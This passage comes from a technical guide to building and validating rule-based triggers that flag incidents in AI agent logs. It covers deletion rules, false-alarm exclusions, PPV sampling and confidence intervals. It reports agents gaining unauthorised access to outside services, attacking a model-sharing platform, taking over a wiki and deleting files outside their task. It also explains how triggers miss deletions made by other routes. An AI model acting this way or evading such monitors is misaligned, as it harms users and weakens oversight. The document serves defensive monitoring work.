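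Agents can also enter the wrong amount in an otherwise valid transaction. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. The call is in the right format and the payment system accepts it, so only a rule with access to the order and the refund policy could identify the error. A fixed limit, such as flagging refunds above $500, would catch some large errors and miss the small ones.

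In other incidents, each step looks acceptable but the sequence is unsafe. Zheng and Yang note this possibility, and OpenAI reported it in agents that run for a long time. An agent might read a confidential file as part of its task, summarise it, and later paste the summary into a public document. A rule can catch this only if someone anticipated that combination of steps.

An omission can be easier to detect if the required order of steps is known. Zheng and Yang give the example of a policy that requires the agent to describe an action, wait for the user to confirm it, and only then carry it out. A program can look for actions with no confirmation before them, as long as the log keeps user messages in order. It cannot easily check whether the agent described the action accurately, so it may miss cases where the user confirmed something different from what the agent did.

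### How three incidents in 2026 came to light

Anthropic found its cases of unauthorised access in stored transcripts. The January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so under a 30-day retention limit its transcript would already have been deleted.

OpenAI's July disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's review, concerned an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. By 30 July OpenAI had disclosed that the agent had also accessed accounts at four other public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). Such access would normally appear in both the agent's tool calls and the affected services' login records,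 so either the agent's operator or the service may notice it first.

In another case, a group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year. Fortune (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. If the employees' account is right, much of the delay came after people inside the company knew. Better triggers help a developer notice an incident sooner, but they don't affect how long it then takes to tell anyone else.

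The cases also show that the date an incident becomes public is a poor measure of detection time. To measure detection time properly, a developer would have to publish when the event occurred, when someone first noticed it, and which record led to the discovery.

### What the Agent Incident Registry can say

A team choosing its first triggers will want to know which incidents are most common. The Agent Incident Registry catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events from 2022 to 2026. Kumar and colleagues compiled it by searching 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news reports, and merging duplicates among 602 candidates. Each entry has at least one source and a supporting quotation.

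| How the event became public | Entries | Entries with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

In the catalogue, 38% of entries involve actual harm, but this percentage is a poor measure of how risky agents are, because more than half of the entries are vulnerabilities or demonstrations, which almost never involve harm to a real party. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the percentage would fall even if agents caused just as much damage.

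The share of entries that involve actual harm depends heavily on which sources are included. Among the 336 entries in which a generative AI system acted as an agent, 24% involve actual harm. Without the largest source, a site run by independent researchers, the figure rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

Kumar and colleagues state that the registry cannot provide incident rates. Nobody knows the total number of agent runs from which the 487 entries came, and the news seldom covers safeguards that worked. An entry may also represent anything from one deleted database to a campaign with thousands of victims. The researchers searched in English, and they declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells agent-security products. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's decisions, so there is no independent measure of how consistent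 the labels are.

The registry also has few of the details needed to write a trigger. The agent's tool access is unknown in all 487 entries, and 390 do not record whether a safeguard worked. Public reports rarely include the underlying traces, so a team can learn that an agent deleted a database but usually not what the command looked like in the log.

The registry documents kinds of failure that have happened, which makes it a useful source of test cases. The 92 safety failures, none of which involved an attacker, include destructive shell commands and material that an agent published without instruction. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark that Kumar and colleagues compared with the registry, depend on text planted by an attacker. A team that tested its triggers only on such attacks would not learn how well the triggers detect an agent's own mistakes.

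An event enters the registry only if someone noticed it and made it public. A deleted production database is hard to overlook, but a wrong revenue figure may never be noticed, so errors like the wrong figure probably make up a larger share of actual incidents than of registry entries.

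## How is a trigger written, tested and revised?

A program cannot run a trigger such as "flag deletions outside the task's folder" until someone decides which commands count as deletions, how to identify the task's folder, and how to treat deletions the user asked for. Hospitals have the same difficulty with phrases such as "unexpected return visit". The Safer Dx Trigger Tools Framework, a published method for writing e-triggers, has seven steps: choose an error, define it, find the data, write the query, test it on records, measure its performance, and refine it. Because the last step changes the rule after the team has measured its performance, the team also needs to test the final version on records it has not used before.

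### From a definition to a rule

The first step is to define the incident, because reviewers will use the definition to decide whether each flag was right. The Safer Dx framework recommends targeting errors with clear evidence of a missed opportunity. Its main example is a chest X-ray that suggests lung cancer but that nobody follows up in time. "In time" has no standard meaning, so clinicians have to agree on one. The example uses 30 days, which leaves time to act before the disease progresses much.

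The protocol *Monitoring Diagnostic Safety Risks in Emergency Departments* describes how one team agreed on triggers using published examples, a survey of medical directors and a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds. The team chose three triggers to try first and three to keep in reserve. But agreement among experts doesn't guarantee that a rule works. The rule for deaths, one of the first three, produced no confirmed case when Mahajan and colleagues ran it.

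For the deletion trigger, a team might define an incident as the agent deleting, or trying to delete, a file or folder outside the task's folder without the user's approval, unless it is a temporary file that the agent created in the same run. Including attempts extends the definition to near-harm.

The team then chooses the unit that the rule examines. Dubois and colleagues note that a single tool call is enough to identify a timeout, but an inconsistency may only show up across a whole conversation. A deletion shows up in one call, so the program can check calls one by one. It should still count flags by trace, or one clean-up with 300 delete commands would produce 300 flags. Other checks need a wider unit. If an agent passes a deletion to a subagent, the user's approval may be in the parent agent's trace, and the program has to search the whole session to find it. An agent that deletes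 one file in each of a user's 50 sessions stands out only if the program counts by user.

Next, the team translates the definition into log fields. The emergency-department protocol expresses its criteria in SQL, a language for querying databases, and the queries need adapting even between two health systems that use records software from the same vendor. According to the Safer Dx framework, definitions often have to change once a team knows what data it has. An agent's log can also lack data that a definition needs. For example, the command `rm notes.txt` deletes a file but doesn't specify the folder, so if the log omits the current folder, the program must reconstruct it from earlier commands.

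The remaining choices narrow the rule. Inclusion criteria pick out the records at risk, and exclusions remove cases known not to be incidents. The hospital rule for deaths, for instance, excludes patients in palliative care. A time window limits how far apart two events can be. A window for return visits that is too short misses slow-developing illnesses, and one that is too long brings in unrelated ones. A threshold sets the amount needed to raise a flag. The table gives one set of choices for the deletion trigger.

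| Choice | Deletion trigger |
|---|---|
| Unit | Each target of each delete command, with at most one flag per trace |
| Fields | Shell commands, current folder, task folder, file creation, approval records |
| Inclusion | The target is outside the task folder, or the program cannot work out where it is |
| Exclusions | None in the first version |
| Time window | An approval counts only if it comes before the deletion, in the same session |
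| Threshold | One file, since it could be somebody's only copy |

### A first version of the deletion trigger

In pseudocode, which sets out a program's logic in near-English, the first version looks like this:

```
for each trace in the log:
    for each shell call in the trace:
        for each delete command in the call:
            for each target of the command:
                path = full path of the target
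                if path is unknown:
                    flag the trace
                else if path is outside the task folder:
                    flag the trace
```

Many mistakes happen in the line that works out the full path. If the task folder is `/work/report`, a program that compares only the opening characters will treat `/work/report-old` as part of it and miss a deletion there. Two dots in a path mean "one folder up", so `/work/report/../budget` is outside the task folder even though it begins with that folder's path.

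Some paths can't be worked out from the log. The command `rm -rf $OUTPUT/*` deletes the contents of whatever folder the variable OUTPUT names. If the variable is empty, the command targets every top-level folder on the machine. The log contains the command's text but may not contain the variable's value, so the rule flags the trace when the path is unknown.

Besides `rm`, the list of delete commands should include `find` with its delete option and `git clean`, which removes files that the version-control system Git is not tracking. The Safer Dx framework advises checking individual criteria on a small sample of records before relying on the full rule. A programmer could take 20 shell calls that the rule treats as deletions and 20 that it doesn't, and check whether the rule classified each one correctly.

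### Two rounds of false alarms

The team tries the rule on development records, which are traces it can reread freely while revising the wording. This invented example has 5,000 of them. The first version flags 120 traces, and reviewers confirm 12 of them as incidents, a PPV of 10%.

Reviewers don't always have to read every flag to find the common causes of false alarms. *Development and validation of trigger tools in primary care* (Dhamanti, Zairina and colleagues, 2025) reviews five studies, three of which built triggers of the kind described here. In one of the three, Knoll and colleagues looked for patients with poorly controlled diabetes who had not had a follow-up blood test. In each round, clinicians read 20 charts and the team adjusted the definitions, until they reached what they called saturation.

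In the first round of the deletion example, 70 of the 108 false alarms involve temporary files that the agent itself had created. Skipping everything in the computer's temporary folder would remove all 70, but also one of the 12 incidents, in which the agent deleted another program's half-finished results. A narrower exclusion skips a temporary file only if the log shows that the same run created it. This keeps the incident and removes 66 of the 70 false alarms. In the other four, a script created the file and the log did not record its creation.

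The second version flags 54 traces, of which 42 are false alarms. In 30 of these, the user had approved the deletion. The team could skip any deletion that follows a user message containing "yes" or "delete", which would remove all 30 false alarms but also two real incidents. In one, the user agreed to delete a folder called `drafts-2024`, and the agent also deleted `drafts`. In the other, the user's "yes" answered a different question. A narrower exclusion skips a deletion only if the system had already recorded an approval for that exact path. It removes 24 of the 30 false alarms and keeps both incidents. The other six false alarms remain because those users gave their approval in ordinary conversation.

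With both narrow exclusions, the third version reads:

```
for each trace in the log:
    for each shell call in the trace, in order:
        for each delete command in the call:
            for each target of the command:
                path = full path of the target
                if path is unknown:
                    flag the trace
                else if path is inside the task folder:
                    skip this target
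                else if path is in the temporary folder
                        and this run created the file:
                    skip this target
                else if the system recorded an approval
                        for this path before this call:
                    skip this target
                else:
                    flag the trace
```

The next table compares the versions, with a last row for a rule that uses both broad exclusions instead.

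| Version | Flagged traces | Incidents | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No exclusions | 120 | 12 | 108 | 10% |
| 2. Narrow exclusion for temporary files | 54 | 12 | 42 | 22% |
| 3. Narrow exclusion for approvals as well | 30 | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Both broad exclusions | 17 | 9 | 8 | 53% |

The broad exclusions produce the highest PPV, so a team that judged versions by PPV alone would choose them, but they lose a quarter of the incidents. The loss is visible here only because reviewers read all 120 flags before anyone wrote an exclusion. If the team had started with the broad rule, it would have counted nine incidents and had no reason to suspect more.

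Narrow exclusions can remove incidents too. If an agent overwrites a colleague's temporary file and later deletes it, a program that misclassifies the overwrite as creating a new file will skip the deletion. A user may approve deleting a folder without knowing what is in it. The rule should accept approvals only from the system that records them, because a web page or email could contain text that looks like a user's consent. A sensible precaution is to save the excluded matches in a separate list, with the reason for each, so that a reviewer can check a few from time to time.

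### How many false alarms are acceptable?

One study reviewed by Dhamanti and colleagues looked for patients in the US Department of Veterans Affairs system whose signs of bowel or liver cancer had not led to timely tests. For practical reasons, it required a PPV of at least 50%. The review presents this figure as a general requirement, but a minimum PPV makes sense only for a particular task and budget. Seven triggers for dental harm in the same review had PPVs between 9% and 23%. A 50% minimum would have excluded all seven, yet reviewers who read 1,885 of the charts those triggers flagged found harm in 305.

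Kirgis and colleagues argue that the acceptable errors depend on what the team wants to establish. For a safety search, a few confirmed incidents may be enough, because even one deleted database requires action. False alarms take reviewers time to read, but they are removed before anyone draws a conclusion, whereas nobody corrects a miss. A study of whether some behaviour makes agents fail more often needs a rule that better balances false alarms and misses, because both can distort its result.

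In the deletion example, this argument supports using the narrow exclusions. They leave 13 more traces to read than the broad ones, and three of those 13 contain incidents.

However, this argument assumes that people can easily check every match by hand, but a rare incident can come with a great many false alarms, as the estimate for Anthropic's runs showed. A team that wants to avoid misses should therefore start with a broad rule, count the flags it produces, and add only enough exclusions to leave a number it has time to read.

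### Pattern scanners in Inspect Scout

Inspect Scout is an open-source library for searching agent transcripts. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the UK AI Security Institute built it in close cooperation with the company Meridian Labs. Meridian Labs' *Grep Scanner* describes the library's tool for finding fixed patterns, which is named after grep, a long-established text-search command.

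By default, the tool searches for an exact string, whether or not letters are capitalized. It can also use regular expressions, a notation for patterns such as "any web address". For each transcript, it returns the number of matches. For each match, it returns up to 50 characters on either side and a reference to the message or event, so a reviewer can go straight to it. The user can label groups of patterns, for example one for errors and another for secrets, and get a separate count for each.

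By default, a short pattern such as `rm` also matches "permission", "confirm" and "terminal". An option for whole words removes these matches. But a search of tool events covers the tool's name, arguments and result together, so the rule would still match if the agent only opened a manual page that mentions `rm`.

A text pattern also cannot work out a full path or check who created a file. For rules that need these checks, Scout users can write their own program, called a custom scanner (Meridian Labs, *Custom Scanners*), that works on a whole transcript, a single message or an event. The deletion trigger could use a quick pattern search to find transcripts that contain delete commands, then a custom scanner to check the paths. Scout can also search approval events, which contain the tool call and the decision, so the data for the second exclusion may already be available.

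According to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, an error does not stop a Scout scan, and the user can later mark the scan as complete and ignore the errors. A transcript may therefore have no flag because the scanner failed to read it, so a team should count such transcripts separately from those that were read and didn't match.

### The validation workflow

Dubois and colleagues set out four steps for finding out how well a scanner works. Their guide is mainly about language-model scanners, but the steps suit fixed rules as well:

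1. Run the scanner over the transcripts.
2. Draw a stratified sample, meaning one that takes a set number from each group, such as flagged and unflagged transcripts.
3. Have people label the sample.
4. Compare their labels with the scanner's output and calculate measures such as precision and recall.

The guide stresses that if a scanner reports only its matches, the sample must also include transcripts with no matches. For very rare behaviour, it suggests searching a larger collection or starting with a broader scanner. For example, to find agents that cheated by looking up answers online, a team could first flag all internet use and then label those transcripts by hand. The guide also recommends running different kinds of scanner on the same transcripts and reading the cases where they disagree.

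Ideally, the people who label the sample don't know what the scanner found. Knoll and colleagues hid from reviewers which charts the trigger had flagged in their diabetes study. Blinding takes more time because reviewers have to search the whole trace instead of opening it at the flagged command, as they can in routine work.

Scout lets users add labels while they look through a scanner's results, which Meridian Labs describes as a natural way to work. This is convenient during development, but the reviewer has already seen the scanner's answer, which may influence the label. The labels also come mostly from results the reviewer chose to open. For a final test, it would be better to draw the sample at random and label it before looking at any results.

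The choice of unflagged records also affects the figures. The Veterans Affairs study reported a specificity of 81.1% for its bowel-cancer trigger. At that rate, the trigger would have produced about 46,000 false alarms among the 245,158 patients whose records the study searched, but it flagged only 1,073 patients. The researchers must therefore have calculated specificity on a much smaller comparison group. A specificity figure means little unless the study identifies the unflagged records used to calculate it.

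Scout's summary of a scan gives a single figure, balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is better than plain accuracy when most transcripts contain no incident, but like specificity it can be high even when PPV is too low for the trigger to be usable. The trigger in the earlier four-cell table has a balanced accuracy of about 86%, which would stay the same however rare incidents became. Scout shows precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity) in a separate view, but if the team has deliberately added extra incidents to its validation set, precision will be far higher on that set than on the full log.

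### Why the final test needs new records

The team measured the third deletion rule's 40% PPV on the same 5,000 traces it used to write the rule's exclusions. That figure is probably too high, because the team chose exclusions that removed false alarms from those traces, and only some of that success will carry over to new ones. For instance, a single user may have run the same clean-up job every night for a month. The exclusion for approvals would then have removed the same false alarm many times, and it would remove fewer once that user stopped.

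Trying many versions of a rule and keeping the best one inflates its measured PPV, even if no version is an improvement. If 20 different rules each flag 30 traces and all have a true PPV of 30%, the best of them will by luck score about 46% on average. Versions of one real rule share many flags, so the effect is usually smaller. The Spanish surgical study has this weakness because its team picked the 12 best triggers and measured them on the same records used to select them.

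The remedy is to freeze the rule, including its patterns, its exclusions and the program that reads the log, and then run it on test records that nobody used to develop it. Scout helps by storing the scanner's version and settings with each result, along with an identifier for the exact state of the code. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, runs Scout on its own platform, and the example in METR's *running scans* specifies a numbered version of the scanners.

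Suppose the frozen deletion rule flags 36 of the next 5,000 traces and reviewers confirm nine. Its PPV on new records is 25%, well below 40%. The 25% figure is the better guide to the reviewers' future workload, but it is uncertain because it is based on so few flags.

The test traces have to differ in substance from the development traces. If the team splits one month's traces at random, the nightly clean-up job will end up in both halves, and the test will repeat the mistake. Traces from a later period, or from users who do not appear in the development set, provide a harder and more realistic test. Meridian Labs documents that Scout lets a team assign each labelled transcript to a set such as "dev" or "test", but these labels do not prevent anyone from looking at the test set early.

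A test set is also good for only one use. Once the team reads the false alarms from it and writes another exclusion, those traces have become development records, and the new version needs a new test set. Dubois and colleagues warn against fitting a scanner too closely to particular cases, but in their own worked example they changed a definition after seeing the validation results and then compared the revised scanner with the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using, whenever possible, a separate set that played no part in the revisions. Meridian Labs' *Validation* describes Scout's validation sets as a rough guide to how changes in a prompt affect the results.

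When incidents are rare, a new test set may contain one or two, or none. It will still give a reasonable estimate of PPV, but little information about incidents the rule misses. Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic examples when real ones are lacking. For the deletion trigger, a team could build a test machine, have an agent delete harmless files in as many ways as possible, and check which deletions the rule flags. This shows which methods the rule can detect, but not how often agents use them. The team should keep these traces and every confirmed incident, and require later versions of the rule to flag them all.

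### When a tested trigger needs another test

The records that a fixed rule searches change over time. Dubois and colleagues found that different generations of models refused tasks in different words, which is a problem for any rule that searches for phrases. The deletion trigger depends on how the agent deletes files, not on what it writes to the user. If a new model usually deletes files with short Python scripts, its deletions will no longer appear as shell commands. The number of flags will fall, and the team may conclude that the new model is more careful.

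A new set of tools can have the same effect. If developers give the agent a file-management tool, a rule that searches only shell calls will miss every deletion made with that tool. Changes to permissions can also make a safe exclusion dangerous. For example, the approval system might start letting users approve a whole folder, or everything an agent does in a session. If a programmer then updates the exclusion to accept these wider approvals, it will also exclude deletions that the user never considered.

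The kind of test depends on what has changed. If the log format changes, the team can convert its old labelled traces to the new format and rerun the rule, which should produce exactly the same flags. If the model or tools change, the old traces can't be used to test the rule because they show how the previous agent behaved. The team can instead repeat the trial deletions on the test machine before the new agent goes into service. Once the agent is in use, reviewers need to read a fresh sample of its traces, including some that the rule did not flag.

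## How is positive predictive value estimated from a random sample of flagged records?

When a trigger flags more traces than reviewers have time to read, reviewers can estimate its PPV by reading a random sample of the flagged traces. Suppose a team runs a finished trigger over a month's log of 40,000 traces, and the trigger flags 1,200. Reviewers read 200 of these, chosen at random, and confirm 58 as incidents. The estimated PPV is 58 out of 200, or 29%, which implies about 348 incidents among the 1,200 flagged traces.

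### Drawing the sample

The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the rule and list every flag it produced in a stated period.
2. Remove duplicates, so that each trace appears once.
3. Shuffle the list with a random number generator and take the first 200 traces.
4. Have reviewers judge each trace against the written definition of an incident.
5. Divide the number of confirmed incidents by the number of traces reviewed.
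6. Calculate an interval that shows how far chance could have moved the result.

Without step 2, a trace that matched the rule 300 times would have 300 chances of selection. Redundant flags can be common. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) cites a survey of executives at large companies in which 64% of security alerts were redundant. A trace that two triggers flag should appear in the list once, with both triggers noted.

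Shuffling the whole list lets reviewers stop early or carry on past 200 if they have time. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in medical notes that AI systems wrote, a physician planned to judge 45 items in shuffled order but stopped after 30, which were still a random sample. They included 21 of the study's 618 verified errors, and the physician upheld 20 of the 21. But the decision to stop must not depend on the verdicts, because a reviewer who stops after a run of confirmed incidents will tend to overestimate the PPV.

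The denominator is the number of traces in the sample, including those that reviewers dismissed at a glance. The study of US children's emergency departments left out records like these, which is why its estimate was 50.3% instead of 2.6%.

Reviewers will be unable to judge some traces, for instance because the log lacks a tool result, and dropping these traces can also raise the PPV. For *Hippo* (2026), two people checked 100 agent runs that a language-model judge had flagged as successful only by luck. The paper excludes the six runs on which they disagreed or could not decide, and reports that they confirmed 86 of the other 94, or 91.5%. Counting the six as unconfirmed gives 86%. A team can report both figures.

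The newest, easiest or most alarming flags don't represent the whole list, though reviewers may want to start with them. The newest flags may all come from one faulty release or one user's busy week. The flags that are easiest to judge are often short traces, which leave out incidents that build up over many steps.

Alarming flags are more likely than others to be real incidents. Suppose 200 of the 1,200 flags involve a production database and 80% of them are incidents, compared with 20% of the other 1,000. Reading the database flags first is a sensible way to find serious harm quickly, but reviewers who read only those flags would report a PPV of 80%, when the PPV of the whole list is 30%.

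In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), which evaluates automatic detectors of agent behaviour, a reviewer chose which traces to check, guided partly by the detectors' flags. The paper therefore reports the agreement between reviewer and detectors as a description of those traces only, and says they probably include too many that were difficult for the detectors.

### An interval for 58 out of 200

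Another random sample of 200 might have contained 52 incidents, or 65. A 95% confidence interval is a range that accounts for this variation. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true value.

The method in most textbooks, the Wald interval, often falls short of 95%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains the true value. When the true share is 0.5%, it does so 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591, but only 79.2% of the time with a sample of 592. For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative, and they find that the Wilson interval also performs well in larger samples. Its formula is:

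```
centre     = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)
half-width = z × √n / (n + z²) × √( p(1 − p) + z²/(4n) )
interval   = centre ± half-width
```

Here x is the number of confirmed incidents, n is the number of traces reviewed, p is x divided by n, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 58 incidents in 200 traces, the centre is 29.4% and the half-width is 6.2 percentage points, giving an interval of 23.2% to 35.6%. Multiplying by the 1,200 flags gives between about 278 and 428 incidents. This range accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes in judging traces.

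The main alternative is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which statisticians call "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of an approximation. Its lower limit is the PPV at which reviewers would have a 2.5% chance of confirming 58 or more of the 200 records, and its upper limit is the PPV at which they would have a 2.5% chance of confirming 58 or fewer. In the example it runs from 22.8% to 35.8%, so the choice of interval makes little difference.

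The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true PPV is, but it is usually wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless someone insists on the guarantee. Some regulators insist on it, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013). A team that has promised a customer or an auditor a minimum PPV would have a similar reason to use the exact interval.

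The exact interval is also the safer choice for a trigger that is almost always right or almost always wrong. Brown and colleagues show that the Wilson interval's coverage can drop to about 84% when the true share is extremely close to 0% or 100%. The textbook interval fails when reviewers confirm every flag, because it shrinks to zero width. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), people checked 31 runs that a language-model tool had flagged on one agent benchmark, and confirmed all 31. The textbook interval for this result runs from 100% to 100%, while the exact interval runs from 88.8% to 100%.

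Knoll and colleagues used exact intervals for their diabetes trigger, which Dhamanti and colleagues include in their review. The trigger flagged 3,131 patients and had an estimated PPV of 89%, so the team projected that 2,787 of those patients had missed a follow-up test, with an interval from 2,313 to 3,033. Confirming 32 of 36 charts would give an interval that wide. A few dozen reviews can support a useful estimate for thousands of flags, as long as it is reported with its interval.

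### How many flags to review

A team can work out the sample size in advance if it has a rough idea of the PPV. The usual formula is n = z² × p(1 − p) / d², where p is the expected PPV and d is the acceptable margin of error on either side. With a PPV near 30% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 323 reviews.

That figure assumes an unlimited supply of flags. When the list has only N flags, each review leaves fewer unknown, so the required number of reviews falls from n to n / (1 + (n − 1)/N). For a list of 1,200 flags, it falls from 323 to 255.

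| Margin either side | Reviews needed, unlimited flags | Reviews needed, 1,200 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 81 | 76 |
| 5 points | 323 | 255 |
| 3 points | 897 | 514 |
| 2 points | 2,017 | 753 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many reviews if the supply of flagged traces is unlimited. Once the margin is down to about 5 percentage points, most teams would probably learn more by reviewing traces that the trigger did not flag.

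The smaller numbers in the last column apply only to this month's 1,200 flags. To estimate how the trigger will perform on similar logs in future, the team needs a sample of 323 flags, because the 1,200 are themselves a sample. In the running example, reviewers read one flag in six, so the same correction slightly narrows the interval for this month's list, from 23.2% to 35.6% down to about 23.6% to 35.0%.

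The formula requires an estimate of the PPV, which can come from a small pilot. Walji and colleagues, who built the dental triggers described earlier, set their sample size this way. A team without an estimate can assume 50%, the value that requires the most reviews. For a 5-point margin, that means 385 reviews, or 292 if the pool contains 1,200 flagged records. Exact intervals need slightly larger samples. By Thulin's formula, an interval 10 points wide needs about 343 reviews at a PPV of 30%, 20 more than the usual calculation gives.

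### Samples from more than one trigger

Teams often run several triggers at once and want a PPV for each. A simple random sample may contain few flags from the rarer triggers, so reviewers often draw a stratified sample, with a fixed number of flags from each trigger. They then need to weight the results to combine them into an overall PPV.

Suppose the 200 database flags in the earlier example come from trigger B and the other 1,000 come from trigger A. Reviewers read 100 flags from each trigger.

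| | Trigger A | Trigger B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| True PPV | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Flags reviewed | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Confirmed | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Pooling the reviews gives 100 out of 200, or 50%, with a Wilson interval from 43.1% to 56.9%. The true value is 30%, well below the interval. The team would expect 600 incidents among its flags when there are only 360. The estimate is too high because trigger B produced a sixth of the flags but makes up half of the sample.

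To correct it, the team multiplies each trigger's PPV by its number of flags, adds the results and divides by the total number of flags. This gives (1,000 × 20% + 200 × 80%) / 1,200, or 30%. If both triggers flagged some of the same traces, the team has to put those traces in a separate group to avoid counting them twice.

Equal samples also make the combined estimate a little less precise. With 100 reviews from each trigger, the weighted PPV has a margin of error of about 6.7 points. The margin would be 6.4 points for a simple random sample of 200, and 5.5 points for a stratified sample in proportion to the flags (167 from A and 33 from B). Equal samples make sense when the team mainly wants to estimate trigger B's PPV, and proportional samples when it wants the overall PPV.

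In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), people graded a stratified random sample of agent transcripts, and the paper correctly reweights its performance figures to account for the stratification. *Hippo* samples 20 flagged runs from each website, regardless of how many flags each website produced, and does not reweight. It therefore describes its figures as unweighted and limited to the audit sample.

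In the dental study, reviewers found harm in 16.2% of a random sample of the 3,658 flagged charts. Because the triggers' PPVs differed, that figure applies to all the flagged charts only if each trigger's share of the sample was roughly the same as its share of the flagged charts.

### Flags from the same task or user

A single source can produce many flags. Suppose a nightly clean-up job produced 300 of the 1,200 flags, all of them false alarms for the same reason. A random sample of 200 would include about 50 of these. The 29% estimate and its interval remain valid for the month's list, because the job did produce a quarter of the flags.

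However, the interval is too narrow as a forecast for the next month. The team learns little more from fifty verdicts on the same job than from one. If the job's owner switches it off, the PPV on the remaining flags will be about 58 out of 150, or 39%, above the top of the interval.

Clustering also affects the estimate for the current list if reviewers draw tasks or users at random instead of flags. They may prefer this because they only have to learn each task's background once. But flags from one user tend to be right or wrong together, so each extra flag from that user adds less information than a flag from someone new. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flags per user and ρ is the correlation between verdicts for the same user. ρ is 0 if the verdicts are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

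If the 200 flags came from 40 users with five flags each, and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 3. The 200 reviews would then give only as much precision as about 67 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 19.5% to 40.8%, or 234 to 490 incidents. If each user's five flags always had the same verdict, the 200 reviews would give only as much precision as 40 independent ones.

As a simple precaution, a team can report how many tasks and users the sample covers. *One note in three* similarly reports that its 21 sampled errors came from 19 consultations, so clustering could have made little difference. A team can also recalculate the PPV without its largest source of flags. If the result changes a lot, a separate PPV for that source will be more informative than one average.

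### Why PPV falls when incidents are rarer

Even a perfectly drawn sample measures the trigger's PPV only in the log it came from. PPV depends on how common incidents are in that log, as well as on the trigger's sensitivity and specificity:

```
                     sensitivity × prevalence
PPV = ---------------------------------------------------------------
      sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)
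```

The numerator is the share of all traces that contain an incident and are flagged. The denominator adds the share that are flagged but contain no incident. The next table applies the formula to 100,000 traces and a trigger with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| Prevalence | Incidents flagged | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 900 | 89.9% |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 44.7% |
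| 0.1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |

The trigger has the same sensitivity and specificity in all three rows. When incidents become ten times rarer, it catches a tenth as many but raises about as many false alarms, because the number of harmless traces hardly changes. To get back to a PPV of about 45% at a prevalence of 0.1%, the trigger would need a specificity of 99.9%, which means a tenth as many false alarms.

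The precision of prompt injection detectors also falls as injections become rarer. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) uses the error rates of two detectors to calculate their precision for different mixes of harmless and malicious text. The better detector's precision is 89.3% when injections make up 10% of the text samples, 43.1% at 1% and 7.0% at 0.1%. The other's falls from 81.3% to 3.8% over the same range.

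### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

People tend to ignore prevalence when they judge what a positive result means. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel on this error, which is called the base-rate fallacy. In the usual medical example, a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive then has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

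Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to programs that search computer records for break-ins. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives the argument in more detail. Axelsson imagines a small installation that produces a million audit records and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions.

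A detector that never misses an intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would raise about three alarms a day, two of them real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, even a detector that never misses would raise 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concludes that such systems are limited by how well they suppress false alarms, and that designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to find.

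Axelsson acknowledges that the prevalence in this argument is an assumption. The claim that a security officer would soon ignore a system with so many false alarms is also an assumption, because the evidence for it came from studies of power stations and other industrial plants. Even a PPV of 2% is useful for reviewing logs after the fact, because a reviewer reads about 51 events to find one intrusion instead of about 50,000.

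Axelsson also points out that the results depend on the unit of analysis, and this applies to agents too. Suppose a rule raises a false alarm on one tool call in 1,000, and a typical trace has 50 calls. If the errors are independent, the rule will flag about 5% of harmless traces. A false-alarm rate per call is therefore of little use until it is converted into flags per trace.

Erbacher's update of the argument shows that the effect can be extreme when the units are very small. At a false-positive rate of 0.37% per network packet, a site that receives 2.5 terabytes a day would get about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check 12 an hour, so the site would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher notes that the problem is smaller when the unit is a whole session.

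### Why results from test runs do not carry over

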